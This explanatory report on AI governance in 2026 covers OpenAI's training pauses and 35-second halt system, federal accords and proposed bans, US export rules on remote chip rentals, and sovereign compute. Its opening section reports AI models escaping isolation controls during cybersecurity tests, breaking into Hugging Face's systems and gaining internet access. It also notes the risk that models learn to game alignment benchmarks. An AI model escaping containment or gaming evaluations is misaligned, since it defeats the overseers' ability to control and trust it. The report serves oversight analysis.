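OpenAI has shown more about how a company can stop its own work. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also found early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

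In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Near the end of that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, but it calls that standard aspirational.

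OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, describes the controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, nine days earlier.

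The 35 seconds start when somebody orders the stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If those limits still apply, a model could keep working for an hour before the 35-second stop begins. Automatic stops avoid this delay, but only for problems that OpenAI has configured the system to detect.

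Only OpenAI can order a pause in its training, and outsiders would struggle to verify one. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could confirm that OpenAI's chips had gone idle, but they could not easily confirm that it had stopped work on one model, because the chips could switch to another. OpenAI's motives would also be hard to check. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was weighing a slowdown while it was so short of compute that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A company in that position might also have commercial reasons to pause a training run. For a pause to be credible, an outsider would need to see how the company allocates all its chips.

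### The White House Accord and the proposed bans

The main federal measure so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

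Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

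| Measure | Whom it binds | Trigger | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Anthropic, under its own policy | Progress at twice the earlier rate because of AI | Faster compute growth doesn't count towards it |
| OpenAI's pause rule | OpenAI, under its own policy | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | None |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Calendar dates | None in the commitments due by January |
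| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers, if it passes | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Could help to define "advanced" AI |
| Casar's narrower ban | Developers, if Congress enacts it | AI building better AI | Could serve as evidence of a breach |

Unlike the thresholds in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, none of these measures is based on an amount of compute. That suits automated research, but a company can't work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold, as it can when the threshold is set in compute.

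The six companies in the Reuters report are the five largest American developers and Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, although they own the machines on which OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work. An auditor who wanted to compare a developer's account with a cloud provider's records would therefore need to get those companies' cooperation separately.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned in September against moving to audits too soon. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Early auditors can still check facts, such as whether a halt system works or how much compute went to AI-run research.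 They have much less basis for certifying that the research is safe.

Casar's ban would be hard to define. Anthropic estimates that AI already leads part of its research, so a ban on any AI contribution would outlaw current practice, while a ban on only fully autonomous research would take effect after most of the acceleration had happened. Lawmakers could instead cap the compute that a developer gives to AI-directed research. An inspector could check compute use more easily than who led a project, but would have to rely on the developer's own labels for its jobs unless the inspector could read the underlying records.

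### Whether it helps to have only a few developers

Inspection is much easier when there are few companies. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff to assess Anthropic. At that rate, twelve or thirteen people could watch all five of the largest American developers continuously, while fifty developers would take about 125. Few people have the necessary skills, so the larger staff would be harder to find.

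A small group of companies should also find it easier to agree on a pause. The frontier companies have all signed a letter on "pacing" AI development, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the companies to act together and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help monitor them.

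The companies have so far acted separately. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. By late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, but neither had made its slowdown depend on the other's. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, midway through a period in which, according to METR, Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before.

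Competition helps explain this. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A rival that skipped monitoring could spend that compute on research. Competition also led to Anthropic's redactions, which withheld evidence from the public to keep it from competitors.

A small group may also share blind spots. METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, so a flaw in its methods could affect its findings about all of them. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which should help if their methods differ from METR's. Cotra worries that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks, a problem that could affect every company that relies on them.

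The most serious concern is that one company could gain so much power that neither its rivals nor a government could restrain it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its rate of progress while the second company continues at the old rate. A year later, the leader will be 18 months ahead, measured at the old rate. If it keeps its best models internal, outsiders may not notice. If rivals sped up equally, the lead would remain six months of progress at the old rate, which they could cover in about three months at the doubled rate. OpenAI's reports suggest that it is automating its research too. Having several leading developers offers some protection against domination by one of them, but makes the race harder to slow down.

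As of 2026, there is better evidence that outsiders can inspect AI developers than that developers can coordinate with each other. METR showed that a small team can learn a great deal about one developer in eleven weeks, but no two developers have yet publicly agreed to stop the same work at the same time. If two developers paused together, and outsiders confirmed from compute records that neither had moved its chips to equivalent research, that would be strong evidence that having few developers makes AI easier to control. It would support the opposite view if a company cut a pause short because a rival had kept going, or if the leader's internal models pulled further ahead of everyone else's with each assessment. To measure that gap, evaluators would need the same access to at least two developers at once.

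## Controlling remote access to chips: US export rules up to November 2026

US export controls have the force of law, while audits and pauses at AI companies were still largely voluntary at the end of 2026. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep its best AI chips away from Chinese companies. For most of that time the controls covered sales but not rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent one in Malaysia or Thailand. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap abroad but doesn't cover rentals inside the United States.

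### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, decided in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. It confirmed that position in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Export law covered hardware that crosses a border and code that someone abroad can download. When a customer in Shanghai sends a job to a machine in Kuala Lumpur and gets the results back, no controlled item enters China. The seller needed permission to ship the chips to Malaysia only if Malaysia was a restricted destination, and for most of this period it wasn't.

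That position is harder to defend for AI training, because a company that rents chips to train a model keeps the model. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He called remote access "a feature of the last policy".

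Some companies built businesses around this gap. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which was already illegal.

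Nobody has a good count of how much AI compute China rents abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting both chips in China and chips rented abroad. Domestic chips and rentals make up most of that total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could be increasing China's AI compute by more than 60%.

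A December report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, summarised by Rogelberg, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of the US share, and its rentals should equal roughly 60,000 top-end Blackwells by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100s to a Blackwell, that is 150,000 H100-equivalents. If ByteDance accounts for between half and all of the US share, China's remote access worldwide would be roughly 1.2 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This inference is shaky because the estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 Blackwells, but it is consistent with ChinaTalk's finding that rentals are a large part of the computing power China uses.

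### Controls on sales, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the chips' use in supercomputers. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Since then, the main test for a restricted data-centre chip has been a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

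Under the revision, exporters have also needed a licence since November 17, 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company operates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore no longer buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean company that had bought them for itself.

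In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of closed AI models, with most companies due to comply by May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It also set security standards for data centres whose operators wanted advance approval to receive chips. The rule would probably have given the US government some control over chip rentals too, because the government could have attached conditions to the licences that overseas data centres needed.

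The US chipmakers' trade association strongly objected that the government had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and called the rule "poorly calibrated" (SIA, 2025). It rejected the government's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. Allied governments also protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months.

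Dropping the rule also caused confusion about the older controls. The AI Diffusion Rule had folded the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a worldwide requirement, at least for the most powerful chips. When the bureau stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one still applied. About a year later, on May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that it did. Its guidance added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline.

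### Selling H200s on condition of customer checks

In January 2026 the administration loosened controls on chip sales to China itself. Under a rule issued that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to sell certain chips there case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 40,000 TPP, do not.

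Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and production for China must not take foundry capacity away from those customers. The buyer must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

That last condition addressed the risk of remote access ten months before a general rule did. It depends on a Chinese company turning away customers the US government distrusts, possibly including parts of the Chinese state. US officials have few ways to inspect a data centre in China, so they would probably learn of a violation only from intelligence or an insider.

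The rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company might get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused one for the same chips. The easiest option was to rent faster chips from another company in Singapore, which required no licence.

### Congress and the summer of 2026

Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler in 2025, which would amend the statute to extend export controls to remote access. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that a revised version had passed the House with support from both parties, but that industry groups and foreign governments opposed such broad power over an international service. The drafters also have to define which cloud services count as exports. The bill had not become law by mid-November,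 according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The pressure on the administration grew in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the newest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's best chips, some obtained illegally and others accessed remotely through Thailand. Days later, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bureau's enforcement staff began listing the countries where black markets moved chips into China and those where Chinese companies rented them. The rentals, however, were legal, and Stanciuc adds that Commerce had uncertain authority over cloud contracts and had already shelved draft rules, including one on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

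The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule. If he is right, Commerce now decides who gets a licence under a rule it resisted.

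### The November rule for a data-centre operator

The rule controls the chip's "end use", so anyone shipping a chip abroad needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that rents substantial compute to customers the rule covers. This avoids the old question of whether a rental is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. The approach may let the bureau act without the power that the Remote Access Security Act would grant, though nobody has yet tested that in court.

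Suppose that a Malaysian company runs two data centres full of H100s and rents to customers from many countries.

The rule covers the advanced processors in export category 3A090 and the computers in category 4A090, along with related items, software and technology. This includes H100s, H200s and Blackwells, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US export controls usually don't apply to foreign products with only a small proportion of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exception isn't available here, so the chips are still covered when they are built into a foreign-made server.

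The operator has to find out where each customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese. Indirect access counts too, so the operator also needs to know who rents from its resellers. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator that avoids asking can't safely claim ignorance.

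**Amount.** The threshold is 12 million TPP in aggregate, which is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells (just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). If the Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese customer, that uses 7.9 million TPP, and renting out another 300 would exceed the threshold. Descriptions of the rule refer to compute for both "an entity" and "companies", so a cautious operator would add up the compute it provides to all customers from the listed countries.

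**Linked sites.** Splitting the 800 chips between the two buildings doesn't help if the buildings are linked. Morrison Foerster describes data centres as linked if they are networked, including over digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

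If an operator buys chips for a Malaysian bank and finds a Chinese customer two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. This is because export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip never moves. The requirement also covers a new owner that had no part in the original purchase.

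Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or social media posts, are exempt because the government thinks they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese counterpart, could clearly use this exemption. But the same chips can train a language model at night. A provider relying on the exemption needs to know what the customer is running, which providers don't normally inspect. It would have to take the customer's word or use the kind of workload classification that Heim and colleagues studied.

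**Existing customers.** An operator that already served such customers above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to Nvidia's next chips is a serious penalty for a company that plans to expand, but the threat is much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

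Officials review applications case by case. The table shows where this leaves a Chinese-headquartered company that wants American AI chips.

| What the company wants | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To buy H200s for use in China | Licence, considered case by case, with conditions |
| To buy Blackwells for use in China | Licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| To buy advanced chips for a site it owns abroad | Licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
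| To rent more than 12 million TPP at one site abroad, or across linked sites | Licence for the supplier or operator, considered case by case |
| To rent less than that abroad | No licence under the remote-access control |
| To rent for a commercial recommender system abroad | Exempt from the remote-access control |
| To rent in the United States | Outside the remote-access control |

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because it requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A Malaysian operator therefore has to investigate who owns its customers, while an American operator renting the same chips to the same company from a US data centre has no such duty under this rule. The 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers would have partly closed this gap.

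### What 12 million TPP can train

A TPP threshold measures speed, so an operator can check it on the day it signs a contract. It doesn't limit how long the customer uses the chips. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s running for 100 days deliver

760 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, needed slightly more. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token:

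6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the threshold, a customer could train DeepSeek-V3 in a theoretical time of about 127 days. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which would take 760 chips 153 days. So a Chinese company could train another DeepSeek-V3 in four or five months without its provider needing a licence. Using 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of the work, halves the theoretical time but leaves TPP unchanged, because the speed doubles as the bit length halves.

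A cluster of 760 H100s, the size the threshold allows, is far too small to train current frontier models. GPT-6 Astra's training compute of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is about 360 times what such a cluster could perform in 100 days, so the run would take 99 years. Even reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take nearly 13 months.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days |
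| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 385 days |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 10.5 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 99 years |

The threshold is therefore very strict for a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model on rented chips at one foreign site, but it leaves much more room for smaller work. In 100 days, 760 H100s could run 45,600 experiments of the largest size that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed in TasteVal, 40 hours on one chip. If algorithms keep improving even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, then about two years from now the same chips could train in 100 days a model that takes 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP today.

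A customer could also rent from several unconnected providers and stay below the threshold with each. Five such rentals would give it five times the compute of one for experiments or for running finished models, although training one large model across them would be harder. The rule doesn't appear to give providers a way to learn about a customer's other rentals, so the government or whoever sold the chips would have to catch this.

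### Five more countries, and an exemption for American companies

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The government says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

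Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt. In return, the party shipping the chips has to report to the bureau. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only this destination licence, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would still need a licence under the remote-access control.

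Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status under US export law and bans on particular companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These threats matter because American officials need the host government to let them into a data centre in, for example, Johor, or to inspect it for them.

The rule took effect before anyone outside the government could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. The chip industry objected to much the same thing in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration dropped. This rule is narrower and already in force, so its critics will find it harder to get rid of, but they may well win changes to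 the threshold or the definition of linked sites. Morrison Foerster recommends commenting on both.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

The rule depends on operators investigating their customers. They can easily recognise a listed Chinese company, but will find it much harder to trace a new company in Singapore with several layers of owners, or a reseller that won't name its clients. Companies can also move their headquarters. The test may not cover a company that does most of its work in China if its headquarters and ultimate parent are really elsewhere.

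The government then has to check the operators. Epoch AI's location figures suggest that 18% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 went to countries other than the United States and China. Those chips could make up about 4,700 installations of 760 H100-equivalents each. Most will have no Chinese customers, and many belong to the same few companies, so an enforcement agency would have far fewer sites to investigate. But it would first have to identify those sites, and repeat the search whenever customers changed.

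The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an investigation can move. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited its sites with the Singapore police, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported by ABC News. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. In that time, a customer at the new threshold could have trained several models the size of DeepSeek-V3.

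Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents that reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, fewer than half. Rentals may be harder to trace than smuggled chips, which leave shipping records, because the contract and the record of network traffic are both held by a provider that may not want to lose the customer.

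Enforcing the new rule will be hard, but discovering a violation late is more useful than it would be with smuggled chips. A rental needs a working data centre with a large power supply and goes on for months, so an inspector who arrives late can still stop what remains of it. Smuggled chips are usually out of reach once they arrive in China.

Much will also depend on how many licences officials grant. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes two possible directions for US policy: a transactional approach to China, or strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute. Rhodium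 thinks a middle path is more likely. Because officials decide licences case by case, they could take any of these approaches without changing the rule.

About two weeks after the rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that China's largest cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg. The firm doesn't seem to expect the rule to cause rentals to collapse, perhaps because it expects many licences, weak enforcement or a great deal of exempt work.

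### The dispute over earlier deployments

Operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November may also face a problem, because the rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deployments. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, but since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, even to a third country.

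Judging from the two positions, the dispute is probably about what "for" means. If a Singapore company bought 10,000 chips for general use and later rented some to ByteDance, it could reasonably say that it bought them for itself. Its case would be much weaker if it had built the whole data centre to a Chinese customer's order before buying any chips. The government could then argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start, so the exporter had needed a licence.

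An operator that applies for a licence has to tell the government about its Chinese customers. If it fears that the government will treat its past business as a violation, it has a reason to end the contracts or keep quiet and hope that nobody notices, which would make the 90-day deadline less effective. A clear promise not to penalise operators that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would probably bring in more applications, but it would also let some deliberate evaders off.

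### China's own chips

Closing off rentals would hurt China more because it can't yet make enough chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Chips are a bigger obstacle than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

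If Colossus 2, the largest site, has at least as much compute as the Abilene campus (a million H100-equivalents), then Horinger, at 7% of its size, has at least 70,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, those would deliver about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra and more than 90 times the remote-access threshold. This estimate assumes that the whole site could work on one model, and Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speeds in practice. Even so, the comparison suggests that China is far behind in compute but can train big models on its own hardware.

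The rule makes it harder for China to catch up by designing chips at home and having them made abroad. It leaves chip designers in the affected countries with fewer ways to show a foundry such as TSMC that a chip isn't a restricted AI processor. That may slow Chinese designers, but it also gives them another reason to use Chinese factories. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls encourage a rival supply chain, and this applies to controls on rentals too. While Chinese companies could rent Blackwells, they had less reason to use weaker domestic chips.

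If King's figure is right and rentals add 60% to the compute that China would otherwise have, losing all of them would cut its total by three eighths. AI research would then take up to 1.6 times as long, using the same calculation as for a company that loses chips of every kind. This estimate is rough, and the real delay would probably be shorter because China isn't a single company and would not lose every rental.

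### Whether the rule favours American clouds

The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage in the five countries. If Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company both want 10,000 Blackwell chips in Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence that might not come, while Microsoft's supplier can ship without one and report the shipment. Customers who need compute soon will tend to choose Microsoft. This is a prediction from the incentives, since the rule had been in force for less than three weeks when Rogelberg wrote about it and no ownership data yet show such a shift.

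Officials could reduce the advantage by quickly approving licences for local companies with no Chinese customers. Investors could also build in other countries, where non-American companies don't need the destination licence. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expects smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Legitimate builders may also consider some of these places.

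Chinese demand could reinforce the effect of the exemption, because a Chinese company that loses its rental in Thailand can look for one in Texas, where it needs no licence under this rule. But it may not want to. Rogelberg reports that the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies mostly prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. Some of ByteDance's American rentals may also be unrelated to training models in China, since it still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business. If rentals in the United States grow anyway, more Chinese training runs will be within reach of American courts and inspectors, on machines whose owners don't yet have to tell the government who their customers are.

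## Judging whether sovereign compute is independent

Countries that depend on American chips and clouds have seen that the US government can restrict both. Many now want sovereign compute, but few projects sold as sovereign would free them from needing foreign consent. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that some people use "sovereign" to mean complete self-sufficiency, and others to mean more control over systems that foreign companies still supply. Because the term is used both ways, an analyst judging a project has to ask who could stop the machines and who could demand access to them.

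### Six questions to ask of any project

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides compute sovereignty into three levels. The first three questions below cover these levels, and the other three cover legal power, supply and capability.

1. Where does the data centre stand?
2. Who owns and runs it?
3. Who makes the chips?
4. Whose law can compel the operator?
5. Who can cut off new chips, software updates or the service itself?
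6. Can the site train large models, or only run them?

Who owns sovereign compute and who operates it are separate questions. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. A ministry that owns a data center but needs a foreign vendor's engineers to administer it doesn't have that control.

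A foreign government can order an operator to hand over data or to stop serving a customer, for example under sanctions. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, and China has comparable laws. Encryption helps only against demands for data. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems, which makes their stored data unreadable to Microsoft, but Microsoft could still turn off the service. Encrypting stored data also does little to protect a training run, because the chips have to work on readable data unless the job runs under confidential computing.

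Cutting off new chips works slowly, since the chips already in a data centre keep running. Suppose a country has 4% of the world's AI compute and can't buy any more. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the country's share will fall to about 1.2% after one year and under 0.4% after two, even if none of its chips fail. Export controls can also delay a project before it opens. Meinhardt and colleagues report that US controls held up Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A private partner can also withdraw without a government order, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate UK project.

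Which question matters most depends on what the government wants. A health ministry worried about patient records should care most about whose law can compel the operator. A government that wants to train its own large model should start with the last question.

### What the census of cloud regions shows

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu tested their three levels with a census of the cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres) of nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the global market. Three of the providers are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results, which date from June 2025. Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI accelerators, and these were in 33 countries. Chips suitable for training were available in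 24 of those countries, and the other nine could only run models.

The number of countries with sovereign compute falls quickly as the definition gets stricter. If a data centre on the country's territory is enough, 33 countries qualify. If a domestic company must also own it, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. If the chips must be domestic too, only the United States and China remain, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally doesn't guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run the facilities.

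The census is a poor guide to how much compute a country has, because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with hundreds of thousands. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with accelerators, about the same as the EU's 27, and China had 22. But the United States has 72% of the world's computing power, while all countries other than the United States and China together have 18%.

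A location also needs little to count as "able to train". The OECD now runs an automated version of the census, which checks providers' public listings and rates each location by the best chip on offer. A location offering Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, goes in the top tier however few it has. The OECD's version doesn't yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave, and both versions leave out chips that nobody rents through a public cloud, including those in government supercomputers. A country can therefore be missing from the census and still have a useful national supercomputer.

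Comparisons over time also need care. According to the OECD, a 2023 pilot found 187 regions in 39 economies but covered only six providers. Adding three more providers accounts for some of the increase to 225 regions.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that private consortia would build and the public sector would partly use. EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating states, set the terms in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Four medium-sized sites must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each and grow to 75,000. Three larger ones must start with at least 40,000 each and grow to 100,000. If all seven are built, the required total is 220,000 in the first phase and 600,000 in the second, although consortia may build more.

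The rules on location and control are strict. The sites must be in the EU, and each consortium must have a lead coordinator that EU entities or citizens effectively control. EuroHPC JU defines control broadly enough to include vetoes, board composition and financial ties, so a European shell company with an American parent would not qualify. The coordinator or a European hosting entity must run critical services from within the EU, and operational data must stay there.

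But a large customer can avoid most of the sovereignty conditions. American hyperscalers may become "anchor customers" with operational autonomy over the capacity they rent, and the conditions may not cover their services. If Microsoft rented half of a gigafactory, European law would govern the building, but an American court could still compel Microsoft, which would be using half the chips. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the customers big enough to make such sites profitable are likely to include the companies whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce.

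The chips will mostly be American too. Quartz (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. EuroHPC JU expects each site to have a European software stack within four years of becoming operational, but it only encourages the use of European chips.

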